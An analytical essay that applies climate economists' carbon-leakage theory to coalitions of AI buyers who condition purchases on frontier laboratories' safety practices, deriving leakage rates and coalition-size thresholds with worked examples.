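# Leakage of Demand from AI Buyers' Coalitions That Set Safety Conditions

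## What a buyers' coalition would try to do, and what leakage means

A conditioning coalition is a group of buyers who agree to purchase artificial intelligence only from vendors that meet stated safety conditions. The most important vendors here are laboratories that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One worry is that a laboratory could lose the coalition's members as customers, sell to other buyers instead and otherwise carry on as before. Climate economists call the same problem leakage, and they have spent three decades working out how it happens and how large it is.

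Suppose a laboratory earns $10 billion a year, and firms that account for $2 billion of that announce that they will leave unless it lets outside experts test each new model before release. They have reason to insist on outsiders because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), people outside the leading developers lack reliable ways to judge whether the developers' safety claims are accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 has already had such testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists American and British government institutes and a Microsoft team among its outside testers. The longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks, and the deepest access included a version of the model without safety filters. The firms in the example want to make tests like these a condition of sale, so that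 skipping them costs the laboratory money.

If the laboratory agrees, the testers may delay a launch or find a fault that the engineers then repair. Every customer gets the tested model, including those outside the coalition. The agreement has changed laboratory conduct, meaning how the company trains, tests, secures and releases its models.

Now suppose the laboratory refuses and the firms leave. A defence ministry signs a contract for $900 million, foreign companies and new subscribers bring in another $700 million, and revenue settles at $9.6 billion. The laboratory releases its next model untested. The only change is in the sales mix, which is how the laboratory's sales are divided among kinds of customer.

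The outcome could also fall in between. A laboratory that replaced only half of the lost money might train its next model later, but no more carefully. It might also sell the coalition a separately tested edition and everyone else the ordinary one, a form of what economists call reshuffling. But the coalition aims for the first outcome, and its chance of achieving it depends heavily on how easily the laboratory can replace the lost business.

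### Carbon leakage

Carbon leakage occurs when a climate policy causes emissions to rise outside its reach. When a country taxes carbon, its own emissions fall, but a rise abroad offsets part of the reduction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, defines the term broadly to include any offsetting increase through changes in consumption, production, prices, land use or trade (quoted in full in Görlach and Zelljadt, 2018, *Forms and Channels of Carbon Leakage*). Leakage can also happen within a country. If only firms above a certain size pay for their emissions, production can leak to smaller firms. This matters for AI because a coalition's boundary would run between customers rather than territories.

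Economists usually give leakage as a rate:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside ÷ cut in emissions inside

If a group of countries cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes a year, and the policy causes other countries to emit 20 million tonnes more, the leakage rate is 20 per cent and the world's emissions fall by 80 million tonnes. The rate could in theory exceed 100 per cent if all the lost production moved to dirtier plants, but Görlach and Zelljadt report that researchers think this unlikely.

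Under these definitions, a change counts as leakage only if the policy causes it. Aluminium production in the European Union had been declining since the late 1990s, well before the Union began to charge for emissions, so most of that decline cannot count as leakage. Similarly, if the laboratory in the example would have won the defence contract anyway, the contract did not replace the coalition's money, and the coalition's departure cost the laboratory more than its accounts suggest.

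*Unilateral CO2 Reductions and Carbon Leakage* (Felder and Rutherford, 1993) is an early and influential analysis of leakage. It uses a model of the world economy with six regions, run from 1990 to 2100 in ten-year steps. When the rich countries of the OECD cut emissions alone in the simulations, emissions leaked to other regions by two routes.

One way leakage happens is that production moves abroad. Steel, cement and similar basic materials become more expensive to make in countries that restrict emissions, so plants elsewhere make more of them. Görlach and Zelljadt point out that little production can shift in the short run if every foreign plant is already running at capacity, whatever the difference in carbon costs. Over time, companies can build new plants where the rules are looser.

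The other route is the price of fuel. If the OECD countries import less oil, the world price falls and countries outside the policy burn more. This assumes that producers keep pumping roughly as much as before, so the price drops until somebody buys the surplus. Görlach and Zelljadt note that OPEC, the group of oil exporters, might instead cut output to hold the price up, in which case less would leak.

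### From emissions to AI purchases

The parts of the climate story have fairly direct counterparts in AI purchasing.

| Climate policy | AI purchasing |
|---|---|
| Countries that restrict emissions | The conditioning coalition |
| Emissions | Risky laboratory conduct, such as releasing models without outside tests |
| Countries without restrictions | Outside buyers: all customers who do not apply the coalition's conditions |
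| Leakage rate | Quantity leakage: the share of the coalition's withdrawn purchases, in units of AI use, that outside buyers take up |

The fuel-price route is the closer match of the two, because a coalition works by withdrawing demand. When its members leave, the chips that served them fall idle. The laboratory can then lower its prices, raise subscribers' usage limits, or accept contracts it previously had no room for. Like an oil exporter, it can also decline to sell the surplus, but it has the further option of using the spare chips to train its next model.

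The production route operates when a laboratory accepts the conditions. Testing takes time and money, and buyers outside the coalition who do not care about it may switch to a rival that accepted no conditions. The business moves between suppliers, so the analogy does not depend on any company moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* gives good reasons to think that none could, since a large share of the computing power that the leading companies use is probably in the United States, and any bank or cloud provider that helped with an illegal move would face legal consequences.

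The analogy with climate policy is imperfect in two ways. First, a laboratory trains a model once and sells access to it to many customers. If the coalition gets the outside tests it asks for, non-members get a tested model too, so the benefit spreads beyond the coalition, whereas the benefit of a climate policy would leak away. Second, the coalition has little room for partial success. A steelworks emits carbon with every tonne it makes, so a climate policy that half succeeds still makes some tonnes cleaner. If the coalition fails, its members' refusal to buy leaves the model unchanged.

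Because a laboratory trains a model once and sells it to many buyers, any single buyer also has less influence over what the laboratory builds. In a handbook on AI and energy use, the research institute Data & Society (2026) advises public agencies that the more a buyer can customise a product, the more it can shape the product's development. It adds that most government AI runs on an outside developer's servers. A buyer of a standard service like that can do little to affect how the laboratory makes it, apart from threatening to go elsewhere.

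The analogy is also weak because every unit of fuel burned emits carbon dioxide, whereas the gravest risks from AI come mostly from how a company develops its models and much less from each unit it sells. A company that builds a dangerous model runs a risk even if it never sells it. For example, thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, covers the safety policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI's, which requires safeguards during development for models in its most dangerous class, "irrespective of deployment plans".

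Leaked sales and leaked emissions do different kinds of damage. Twenty million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide abroad are harmful in themselves. But when a coalition member gives up some AI use, the direct harm may be much the same whether or not an outside buyer takes it over. Sales matter mainly because they pay for the next round of training, so quantity leakage needs a companion measure, revenue leakage, which is the share of its lost coalition revenue that the vendor recovers from outside buyers. In the invented case, the vendor recovers $1.6 billion of the $2 billion it lost, or 80 per cent, provided it would not have won the new contracts anyway.

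Some harms, however, grow with use. A customer may use a model for fraud or a cyberattack, and if an army replaces a hospital as a customer, the same model is used for different purposes even though the laboratory's conduct is unchanged.

### Two kinds of condition

Whether a laboratory can satisfy a coalition without changing its conduct depends heavily on what the coalition asks for. A product-level condition is one that a vendor can meet for some customers and not others. In the autumn of 2026, the General Services Administration, a US government purchasing agency, issued a clause that is largely of this type. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause protects data from government use, requires "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and obliges contractors to supply certain documents on request. A company could honour most of this in its government contracts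 without changing how it serves other customers or trains its next model.

A laboratory-level condition binds the whole company. One example is a requirement for outside testing before any release, not just releases to coalition members. Another is protection of model weights, since a laboratory cannot secure a model for one customer and leave it exposed for the rest. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies commit to safeguards at deployment, some of which could vary by customer. Eight also state conditions under which they would halt development, and a halt would affect every customer. A coalition could start by asking laboratories to keep the company-wide promises they have already published, which they are otherwise free to revise.

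Some theoretical work suggests that this distinction matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a game in which one company creates a general-purpose system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can leave the technology less safe than no standard would. Suitable standards on both the creator and the specialists can raise both safety and performance. The result concerns regulation, so it applies only loosely to a buyers' coalition, which cannot impose fines. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a modest demand at the point of use will always do some good.

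A coalition that wants to change a laboratory's conduct therefore has to ask for laboratory-level conditions. These are likely to be more expensive to grant, because the laboratory bears their cost across all its sales, not only sales to members.

### Who could take the coalition's place

Four groups of outside buyers could replace a coalition's members: defence, foreign, consumer and less scrupulous enterprise customers. They would not put the same pressure on a laboratory.

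Defence ministries and intelligence agencies may want the opposite of what a coalition wants. A 2026 essay in Just Security described the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access to AI models, which Anthropic resisted. The essay urged the other leading companies to refuse as well, and warned that if they exploited Anthropic's restraint instead, every powerful customer would learn that safety limits are negotiable. A laboratory that turned to such a buyer to replace the coalition's money might have to loosen its safety limits.

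Foreign companies and governments may have other priorities, or may distrust conditions written by organisations in another country. Consumers are numerous, and each spends little. In a forum discussion titled *Boycott OpenAI*, one commenter argued that a person who gives up an AI product generally suffers more than the company does, and that donating less than a dollar a month to AI safety groups would offset a ChatGPT subscription. The commenter gave no calculation for that figure, but it is hard to dispute that one consumer's spending matters little to the company. This helps explain why buyers would want to organise and why most consumers probably will not.

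The remaining group is firms in the same industries as the coalition's members, with the same uses for AI, that do not ask about safety or do not let the answer affect what they buy. They are probably the easiest replacement customers for the laboratory to serve, because they want the products it already sells to the members.

### What buyers ask for today

Buyers already act together, but on milder terms. The best-known example is the GovAI Coalition of American public agencies, which began after vendors hesitated to answer questions from the City of San José alone. It now represents over 900 agencies, according to Lipstein (2026) in *Governments Can Advance 'Greener AI' Through the Power of Procurement*. Its main instrument is a form with 23 questions about a particular product. Of the 39 completed forms that Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined in *Disclosure or Marketing?*,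 21 gave no performance results and 22 received the lowest mark for what they disclosed about training data. If vendors leave even product-level questions half answered, they would resist far more strongly if asked to reorganise how they release models. Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, are hopeful about collective bargaining by public agencies, but they call it an untested assumption that the agencies' pooled power can balance that of the large vendors.

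Companies have gone no further. Latitude Media's *Can enterprise AI customers influence Big Tech's energy strategy* describes a group that encourages corporate customers to use contract negotiations and their choice of model as leverage over energy, not safety. The Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* committee brings together large firms in what one member calls a community of practice, which is looser than a purchasing pact. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) comes closer by proposing that suppliers be required to answer governance questions to win public contracts, though this is weaker than requiring them to change their practices.

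Searches of the web and of research preprints found no one who has applied the leakage idea to AI purchasing. A study by the consultancy INFRAS uses the phrase "carbon leakage" in connection with AI, but only in its literal sense of data centres' emissions moving out of reach of carbon pricing. The closest work concerns regulation. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, examines how countries and companies use differences between legal regimes to protect their interests. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that when one country imposes safety rules alone, development and its risks move to less cautious places. A laboratory under pressure from a buyers' coalition, by contrast, does not need to move if it can find other customers.

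## Economic theory: how much withdrawn demand other buyers take up

The share of a coalition's withdrawn demand that other buyers take up depends on how strongly those buyers respond to a lower price, compared with how strongly vendors do. Ordinary supply-and-demand analysis is enough to calculate this share.

### Deriving the leakage rate

Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI use a month at a single market price. A coalition buys 20 of them, so its share, s, is 0.2, and outside buyers take the other 80. Assume for now that no vendor meets the coalition's conditions, so members who leave their vendors go without AI.

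The outside demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which outside buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent. The supply elasticity, h, is the percentage by which vendors reduce the amount they offer when the price falls by 1 per cent.

When the members cut their purchases, vendors have unsold capacity and the price drops. For each 1 per cent that it drops, outside buyers take e per cent more than their 80 units, which is (1 − s)e units. Vendors offer h per cent less than their 100 units, which is h units. The price stops falling once these two responses together account for everything the coalition gave up:

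units withdrawn, for each 1 per cent fall in price = h + (1 − s)e

Only the second term went to outside buyers, so

quantity leakage = (1 − s)e ÷ [h + (1 − s)e]

If e = 1 and supply is fixed, h is zero and leakage is 100 per cent. Vendors have as many units to sell as before, so the price falls until other buyers take the units the coalition no longer buys.

If h = 1, each 1 per cent fall in price leads outside buyers to take 0.8 more units and vendors to withdraw 1. Outside buyers therefore get 0.8 of every 1.8 units the coalition gives up, so leakage is 44 per cent. If h = 4, vendors withdraw 4 units for every 0.8 that outside buyers add, and leakage is 17 per cent. When vendors cut back this readily, the price does not fall far, so outside buyers have little reason to buy more.

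The formula is exact only for a small cut. If the whole coalition leaves and the elasticities are the same at every price, the 44 per cent rises to 47 and the 17 per cent to 18. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) likewise finds that, in fuel markets, this kind of leakage is lower when supply is more elastic and higher when demand is more elastic.

Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derived the corresponding formula for forests, where supply is withdrawn instead of demand. If a government pays some owners to stop felling, the price of timber rises and other owners fell more. In their worked example, the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, and the protected forests had supplied a tenth as much timber as the rest. Under these assumptions, extra felling elsewhere cancels 47 per cent of the carbon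 saved.

They also showed that smaller programmes leak proportionally more. The same is true of buyers' coalitions, because a smaller coalition leaves more outside buyers to respond. With both elasticities at 1, leakage is nearly 50 per cent for a tiny coalition, 44 per cent for one with a fifth of the market and 33 per cent for one with half.

### Units and revenue

Vendors can lose revenue even when outside buyers take every unit the coalition gave up. Suppose again that supply is fixed, that the price starts at $1 a unit, and that the coalition leaves altogether. If e = 1 at every price, outside buyers' total spending doesn't change with the price, so it stays at $80. To sell them all 100 units, vendors have to cut the price to 80 cents. Quantity leakage is 100 per cent, but revenue falls from $100 to $80, so revenue leakage is zero.

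The result is sensitive to e:

| Outside demand elasticity | Fall in price | Quantity leakage | Revenue leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 100% | −80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 11% | 100% | 47% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, outside buyers spend $64 after the price cut, so vendors lose $36 when the coalition withdraws $20. If it is 2, outside buyers spend more than before, and vendors recover almost half of the $20.

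These figures assume that everyone pays the same price, but buyers with large contracts often pay different prices. If a vendor could keep charging its existing customers $1 and sell only the 20 spare units at 80 cents, it would recover $16 of the lost $20, or 80 per cent. This is the same share that the hypothetical laboratory recovered by turning to a defence ministry. Secret contracts make such discounts easier to sustain, though existing customers who learn of the discounts will probably ask for the same terms.

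A vendor might also keep its price unchanged. With e = 1, a monopolist would gain no revenue by cutting its price, and it would have to pay for the electricity to serve the extra units. Vendors cut prices mainly to win customers from one another.

It is unclear how hard AI sellers will compete. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted an industry of three or perhaps four sellers, with margins that are neither astronomical nor zero. With so few sellers, the price could fall by less than the formula implies, and outside buyers would then take up less of the withdrawn demand.

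### When capacity is sold out

The coalition's position is much worse if customers are already queuing. Suppose a vendor charges $1 per unit, can supply 100 units, and has customers waiting for another 30 at that price. If the coalition cancels its 20 units, the vendor sells them to waiting customers at full price, and its revenue is still $100. Quantity leakage and revenue leakage are both 100 per cent, or slightly less if signing up the new customers takes time.

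This lasts only until the queue runs out. If the coalition had bought 40 units instead of 20, the vendor could sell 30 of them to queued buyers at $1. If the vendor did not sell the other 10, revenue leakage would be 75 per cent. To sell them it would have to lower its price, and the earlier analysis would apply from that point on.

*An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 2000) offers one explanation of why a vendor might tolerate a queue rather than raise its price. If customers must make an unrecoverable investment before they can use a product, the vendor may earn more by committing to a price at which some of them go without. The lower price attracts customers who value the product less and would not otherwise make the investment.

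This plausibly describes a firm that has to rewrite its software around a particular model. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, also assumed that AI companies are short of computing power. A coalition therefore cannot assume that vendors will have raised prices enough to leave no buyers waiting.

### When the replacement is riskier

So far every unit of AI use has counted the same. Carbon leakage depends also on how dirty foreign production is, and Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, separates the two influences. If firms inside the policy do not change their technology, carbon leakage equals the share of their lost output that outside firms take over, multiplied by how much more the outside firms emit per unit. The counterpart for AI is

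harm-weighted leakage = quantity leakage × (harm per unit of replacement use ÷ harm per unit of withdrawn use)

For example:

- Hospitals give up 100 units of AI use with a harm of 1 each, so harm falls by 100.
- Outside buyers take up 44 of those units for uses with a harm of 3 each, so harm rises by 132.

Harm-weighted leakage is 132 per cent, so the hospitals have increased total harm by leaving. When quantity leakage is 44 per cent, leaving increases harm if the replacement use is more than 2.25 times as harmful as the use it replaces. When supply is fixed, any riskier replacement increases harm. The same multiplication applies if the business moves to a less careful vendor instead of a riskier use. Climate models also produce rates above 100 per cent. Ritz cites Babiker (2005), in which heavy industry relocates out of the rich countries and leakage ranges from 50 to 130 per cent.

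The third part of Ritz's decomposition is more encouraging. A firm can cut its emissions by making less or by making the same amount more cleanly, and cleaner production leaves outside firms less room to expand. Similarly, a hospital that keeps buying AI but uses it more carefully reduces harm without freeing capacity for other buyers.

The harm ratio would be difficult to estimate. Fowlie and Reguant, in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, point out that policymakers need to know the emissions of the specific foreign producers that would expand, and that national averages can be a poor guide to them. For AI, the estimate would depend on which customer replaces the coalition, and that might be an army or a retail chain. Climate economists can at least measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas the risks of AI use have no common unit.

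### One small buyer in a large market

Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) prove in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* that when a single firm buys less, others buy more, even though the firm is too small to affect the price.

They model one buyer who purchases an amount c, alongside I other buyers and I suppliers, and then let I grow without limit. Each of the other buyers demands D(p) at price p, and each supplier offers S(p). The market clears when

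c + I·D(p) = I·S(p)

Write S′ and D′ for the slopes of supply and demand, where D′ is negative because people buy less at higher prices. Differentiating with respect to c gives the buyer's effect on the price:

dp/dc = 1 ÷ [I(S′ − D′)]

As I grows, this shrinks towards zero. But I suppliers respond to the tiny price change, each by S′ times its size, so the effect on total output is

I × S′ × dp/dc = S′ ÷ (S′ − D′)

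Because I cancels out, total output falls by between zero and one unit for each unit the buyer gives up, however large the market. Other buyers take up the rest, a share equal to −D′ ÷ (S′ − D′), which Kaufmann and colleagues call dampening. In terms of elasticities, this share is e ÷ (h + e), the leakage formula with s close to zero.

Suppose the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, and a firm stops buying 100 units in a market with a million other buyers of equal size. Each of the others buys about 0.00005 units more, too little to notice, but together they buy about 50 more.

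Kaufmann and colleagues argue that a small buyer's average effect is unlikely to vanish, even though real vendors do not adjust their prices by a millionth of a cent. The buyer has a small chance of tipping a vendor into a noticeable price change, to which everyone would respond. They also suggest measuring dampening from existing data, since dampening equals the share of a sales tax that falls on producers. The same two elasticities determine both.

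Even if every buyer cared about the harm as much as a planner acting for society would, together they would still buy too much, because each would know that others will offset part of any restraint. Trammell (2024), in *Ethical Consumerism*, likewise finds that buyers with ethical concerns generally prefer to take into account how their purchases affect prices.

### Switching to a safer vendor

A coalition's members would probably rather buy from a vendor that meets their conditions than give up AI. Kaufmann and colleagues analyse this case too, with a clean and a dirty product that serve buyers equally well. They find that there is always an equilibrium in which both products sell at the same price and a single buyer who switches to the clean one does not change the total output of either. The switch raises the clean product's price very slightly, and other buyers move to the dirty product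 until the prices are equal again.

If the two products cause similar amounts of harm, or if clean producers can expand only a little, this is the only equilibrium. The clean product then earns no premium, so producers have no incentive to develop cleaner methods. This is the theoretical version of reshuffling, and it would work against a coalition that hoped to reward a careful laboratory.

This problem can be avoided when the two products differ enough in the harm they do, because a second equilibrium then exists in which the clean product costs more and buyers with strong concerns pay the difference. AI models are also imperfect substitutes, as Amodei stressed in the interview, and a customer who prefers one laboratory's model will not switch for a small saving.

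A coalition's size can also help. Kaufmann and colleagues consider a market in which the supply of the clean product is fixed and some buyers choose it for its direct effect alone, ignoring how others respond. These buyers bid up the price of the clean product only once their demand exceeds its supply. A coalition bound by a purchasing rule would behave much like them. If careful laboratories could serve 30 per cent of the market, a coalition with 20 per cent would mostly displace their other customers, while one with 40 per cent would have to compete for limited capacity, making careful practice more profitable.

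### Whether buyers expect and mind the offset

Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American consumers online in October 2023 to find out whether people think this way. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region but contained too many graduates and Democrats. Reweighting the answers did not change the results.

Each respondent considered one of eight changes in their own consumption and said how they expected it to affect the world's total consumption. Four of the changes were reductions, such as using 200 gallons less fuel a year, and four were switches, such as buying second-hand clothes instead of new ones. On average, 54 per cent expected total consumption to change one for one with their own, 38 per cent expected a smaller effect or none, and 7 per cent expected a larger one.

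Andre (2025), in *When markets dampen good intentions*, reports that about six in ten people expected an offset for flights and one in three for fuel. When asked to explain their answers, most of those who described a reduced effect said they were too small to matter, and only 38 per cent said that other people would consume what they gave up.

Most respondents who expected a smaller effect expected none at all. Theory predicts some effect from a reduction in consumption unless supply is fixed, but these respondents may well be right about switches between close substitutes.

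The researchers also tested whether people care about the offset. They asked how much respondents would pay to reduce their own contribution to one of four harms: carbon emissions, unrecyclable waste, animal suffering or low wages. In one scenario the world's total fell by the same amount, and in the other it did not fall. Half of the respondents would pay only if the total fell, and 19 per cent valued both reductions equally. The median offer to cut one's own carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne was $50 when global emissions fell by the same amount.

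The answers were hypothetical, and a purchasing manager who has to justify a budget may think differently from a consumer. But if managers are at all like consumers, many will lose interest in a coalition when they expect outside buyers to take up all the demand it withdraws.

### The short run and the long run

How much vendors cut back when the price falls depends heavily on how long they have to adjust. Andre gives the example of a traveller who decides not to fly. The seat is still there, so the airline can lower its fares to fill it. Given a few years, the airline could run fewer flights.

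Total computing capacity is also close to fixed in the short run. Amodei said that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a laboratory's capacity today depends on a forecast it made earlier. If all computing capacity went to customers, quantity leakage would be close to 100 per cent.

A laboratory can, however, use its spare chips for research, which may be worse for the coalition. Amodei gave the simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half on serving customers and half on training, and earns $150 billion in revenue and $50 billion in profit. If a coalition withdrew a fifth of that revenue and nobody replaced it, profit would fall to $20 billion, but about $10 billion worth of computing power would become available for training. Amodei accepted that weak demand in general would lead such a company to train stronger models and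 make less money. A boycott could therefore, for a year or so, speed up the development that worried its members.

In the long run, capacity depends on revenue. Amodei said that laboratories without revenue could not raise money or buy more computing power for the following year. A laboratory that expects a lasting loss of customers will order less computing power, which raises h and lowers quantity leakage.

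It may also be vulnerable to fairly small losses. In another of Amodei's examples, a company that bought $1 trillion of computing power and then earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has spent more cautiously than some rivals because of this kind of risk. That caution also gives Anthropic some protection against a coalition.

Even in the long run, some capacity may leak to other laboratories. If chipmakers are selling everything they can produce, a rival can take over a cancelled order, and the industry trains as much as before. The laboratory that refused the conditions would still fall behind, which would matter a great deal to its managers and investors.

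The long run matters more for laboratory conduct. Managers decide how to test and release a model based partly on what they expect to earn over the years they sell it and its successors, so a few months of lost sales will matter little if they expect other customers to appear. Kaufmann and colleagues note that their dampening result might even reverse when purchases affect a firm's future choices, which is the effect a coalition wants. To influence those choices, a coalition would have to withhold its purchases, or credibly threaten to, for at least the year or two that a laboratory needs to plan its next data centre.

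## How large a coalition must be before a laboratory changes its conduct

Even a coalition that holds together for years can change nothing if enough of the market already meets its conditions. Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram (2008) give an example in *Local Solutions to Global Problems*. Suppose California buys 10 per cent of the world's sea bass and then bans the sale of any caught unsustainably. If more than 10 per cent of the world's catch is already sustainable, dealers can send those fish to California and sell the rest elsewhere. Californians would then eat only sustainable sea bass, but fishing methods would stay the same.

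This is pure reshuffling, which requires that buyers elsewhere do not care how their fish was caught and that dealers can find new customers at no cost. Bushnell and colleagues compare it to a consumer boycott that fails because enough indifferent customers take the boycotters' place. The ban starts to affect fishing only when Californians want more sustainable fish than the world already catches.

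The same test applies to AI. Suppose five laboratories sell 20 units of AI use each, and one of them already meets the coalition's conditions. The coalition buys 10 units, 2 from each laboratory. Its members then move the 8 units they buy from the other four laboratories to the one that meets the conditions. That laboratory is already running at full capacity, so it has to turn away outside customers who buy 8 units, and they go to the other four. Every laboratory still sells 20 units, and none has any reason to change its conduct.

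If the careful laboratory had idle capacity, it could serve the coalition's members without turning away other customers, and its rivals would lose sales. The rivals would then have a decision to make, though they might still find replacement customers or accept the loss.

A larger coalition is also more likely to persuade a rival laboratory to accept its conditions. If the coalition bought 30 units, the careful laboratory could supply only 20 of them. A rival that accepted the conditions could sell the other 10, equal to half of a laboratory's sales. If the coalition bought 22 units, only 2 would be left over, which may not be enough to interest any rival.

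A coalition can therefore guard against reshuffling by requiring something that few laboratories do yet. OpenAI has already let outsiders test a model before release, so a condition that any such test would satisfy might just send members to OpenAI. Requiring two months' access would go well beyond the two to three weeks that GPT-5's testers had. Bushnell and colleagues make a similar point about American states that required utilities to buy renewable power. These rules changed what utilities bought because the plants needed to satisfy them did not yet exist. But stricter conditions cost a laboratory more, so the coalition must be larger to make them worth accepting.

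### The threshold for one laboratory

The simple model below gives an estimate of how much larger the coalition must be by comparing what a laboratory earns if it refuses the conditions with what it earns if it accepts them. The model is new and untested, and its inputs are illustrative.

Let the laboratory's margin, meaning its revenue minus the cost of serving customers, equal 1 before the coalition acts. Assume that every sale earns the same margin. Then let

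- s be the coalition's share of the laboratory's sales
- L be revenue leakage, the share of the lost money that the laboratory recovers from outside buyers
- k be the fixed cost of complying, as a share of the margin on all sales
- d be the share of outside sales that the laboratory loses by complying, for example because testing delays its releases.

A laboratory that refuses loses s and recovers sL, so its margin is

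1 − s(1 − L)

A laboratory that complies keeps the coalition, loses a fraction d of its other sales and pays k, so its margin is

1 − d(1 − s) − k

Complying pays better when

s > (k + d) ÷ (1 − L + d)

The right-hand side is the threshold share. In the first column of results below, k and d are both 5 per cent. Each of the other columns changes one of these values.

| Revenue leakage | k = 5%, d = 5% | k = 5%, d = 0 | k = 10%, d = 5% |
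|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| 80% | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| 90% | 67% | 50% | 100% |

A rise in leakage increases the threshold most when leakage is already high. Going from no leakage to 50 per cent raises the threshold in the first column by 8 percentage points, while going from 80 to 90 per cent raises it by 27. In the earlier example, the laboratory recovered 80 per cent of its losses and the coalition accounted for a fifth of its revenue. With these costs, the coalition would have needed to account for two fifths to change the laboratory's conduct.

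No coalition is large enough to change the laboratory's conduct if k, the cost of complying as a share of its margin, exceeds 1 − L, where L is the leakage rate. With leakage of 90 per cent, the laboratory loses at most a tenth of its margin by refusing, however many customers join, so it will not comply if doing so costs more than that.

The value of k in practice is hard to estimate, but the European Union's AI Act offers a rough guide. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that the European Commission estimated the Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and that an earlier study for the Commission put the increase as high as 17 per cent. The company in Amodei's simplified example has a margin of $100 billion in the sense used here and spends half of that on training, so a 10 per cent rise in training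 costs would make k equal to 5 per cent. Outside testing could cost much less, since it does not require a larger training run. Its main drawback could easily be delay.

The model probably overstates the threshold for two reasons. First, it treats revenue leakage as if it were the share of margin recovered. Suppose a unit of AI use sells for $1 and costs 40 cents to serve. A vendor that replaces coalition members with customers who pay 80 cents recovers 80 per cent of the revenue but only 67 per cent of the margin (40 of 60 cents). Correcting for this lowers the threshold in the first column from 40 to 26 per cent.

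Second, leakage falls as a coalition grows. Suppose a laboratory has a queue of customers waiting to buy, at full price, an amount equal to 30 per cent of what it can supply, and it can find no other replacements. It loses nothing if a coalition with 30 per cent of its sales or less leaves. It cannot replace any sales lost beyond that, and with k and d both at 5 per cent the threshold is 38 per cent. So a coalition that has had no effect at 25 per cent of sales could succeed if its share grew by about half.

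If rival laboratories accept the same conditions, outside buyers who dislike the delays have nowhere better to go, and d falls towards zero. The second column shows how much this helps. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that firms in a market with few sellers can more easily settle on the same response to a rule, and they suggest that the large technology companies may have done this when they applied a European code on hate speech worldwide. A coalition would therefore probably do better to approach all the leading laboratories at once, although the last one to hold out can win the outside customers whom the others annoyed.

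### If members might not leave

So far the model assumes that the laboratory expects every member to leave if it refuses the coalition's conditions. The laboratory may well doubt this, because leaving is expensive for a firm that has built its software around one AI system. If the coalition succeeds, every customer also gets the safer system, including members who would never have left, so each member would prefer to stay while the others leave.

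Let p be the share of the coalition's spending that the laboratory expects to lose if it refuses. The threshold becomes

s > (k + d) ÷ [p(1 − L) + d]

With k and d at 5 per cent and leakage at 50 per cent, the threshold is 18 per cent if the laboratory believes the whole threat, 33 per cent if it expects members to withdraw half of the spending, and 57 per cent if it expects them to withdraw a quarter. Because the formula multiplies p by 1 − L, a threat that only half the members would carry out weakens the coalition just as much as leakage of 50 per cent.

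A coalition can influence p but has little control over L. It can, for example, write the conditions into purchasing rules, so that individual managers don't have to decide whether to leave. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes contract clauses that the GovAI Coalition drafted for its member agencies to use in this way. (One of its two writers worked on AI for San José, which leads the coalition.) Vendors that sign must complete the coalition's fact sheet about their system, keep it accurate and show that they manage bias. These conditions are mild, but a clause that a lawyer inserts into every contract is harder to abandon than a public pledge.

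Members are also more likely to leave a laboratory if another one can supply them. But a careful laboratory with room for all of them makes reshuffling possible. The best alternative supplier for the coalition meets the conditions and can expand quickly, so that it takes business from its rivals without sending its own customers to them.

### Share of a laboratory and share of the market

The threshold share refers to one laboratory's sales, which can differ greatly from a coalition's share of the whole market. Suppose a coalition buys 10 per cent of all AI use. If its members buy only from one laboratory with a quarter of the market, they account for 40 per cent of that laboratory's sales. If they spread their purchases in proportion to each laboratory's size, they account for 10 per cent of each laboratory's sales. In the first case, the coalition would pass most of the thresholds in the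 table at one laboratory and have no leverage at the others.

A laboratory's decision to comply depends on its own exposure to the coalition. The coalition's share of the market matters for predicting where customers will go after members leave. If members move to rivals that are already full, the customers they displace will probably move to the laboratory the members left, and its revenue leakage will be close to 100 per cent. A coalition could thus account for 40 per cent of a laboratory's sales and still be too small a part of the market to hurt it.

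A coalition can sensibly start by concentrating on the laboratory where its members spend most. But a laboratory that complies alone has to compete with rivals that have not complied, so d is higher than it would be if the coalition had approached all the laboratories.

### One version or two

The model also assumes that complying affects all of a laboratory's customers. For many conditions, though, the laboratory can more cheaply make a separate version for members.

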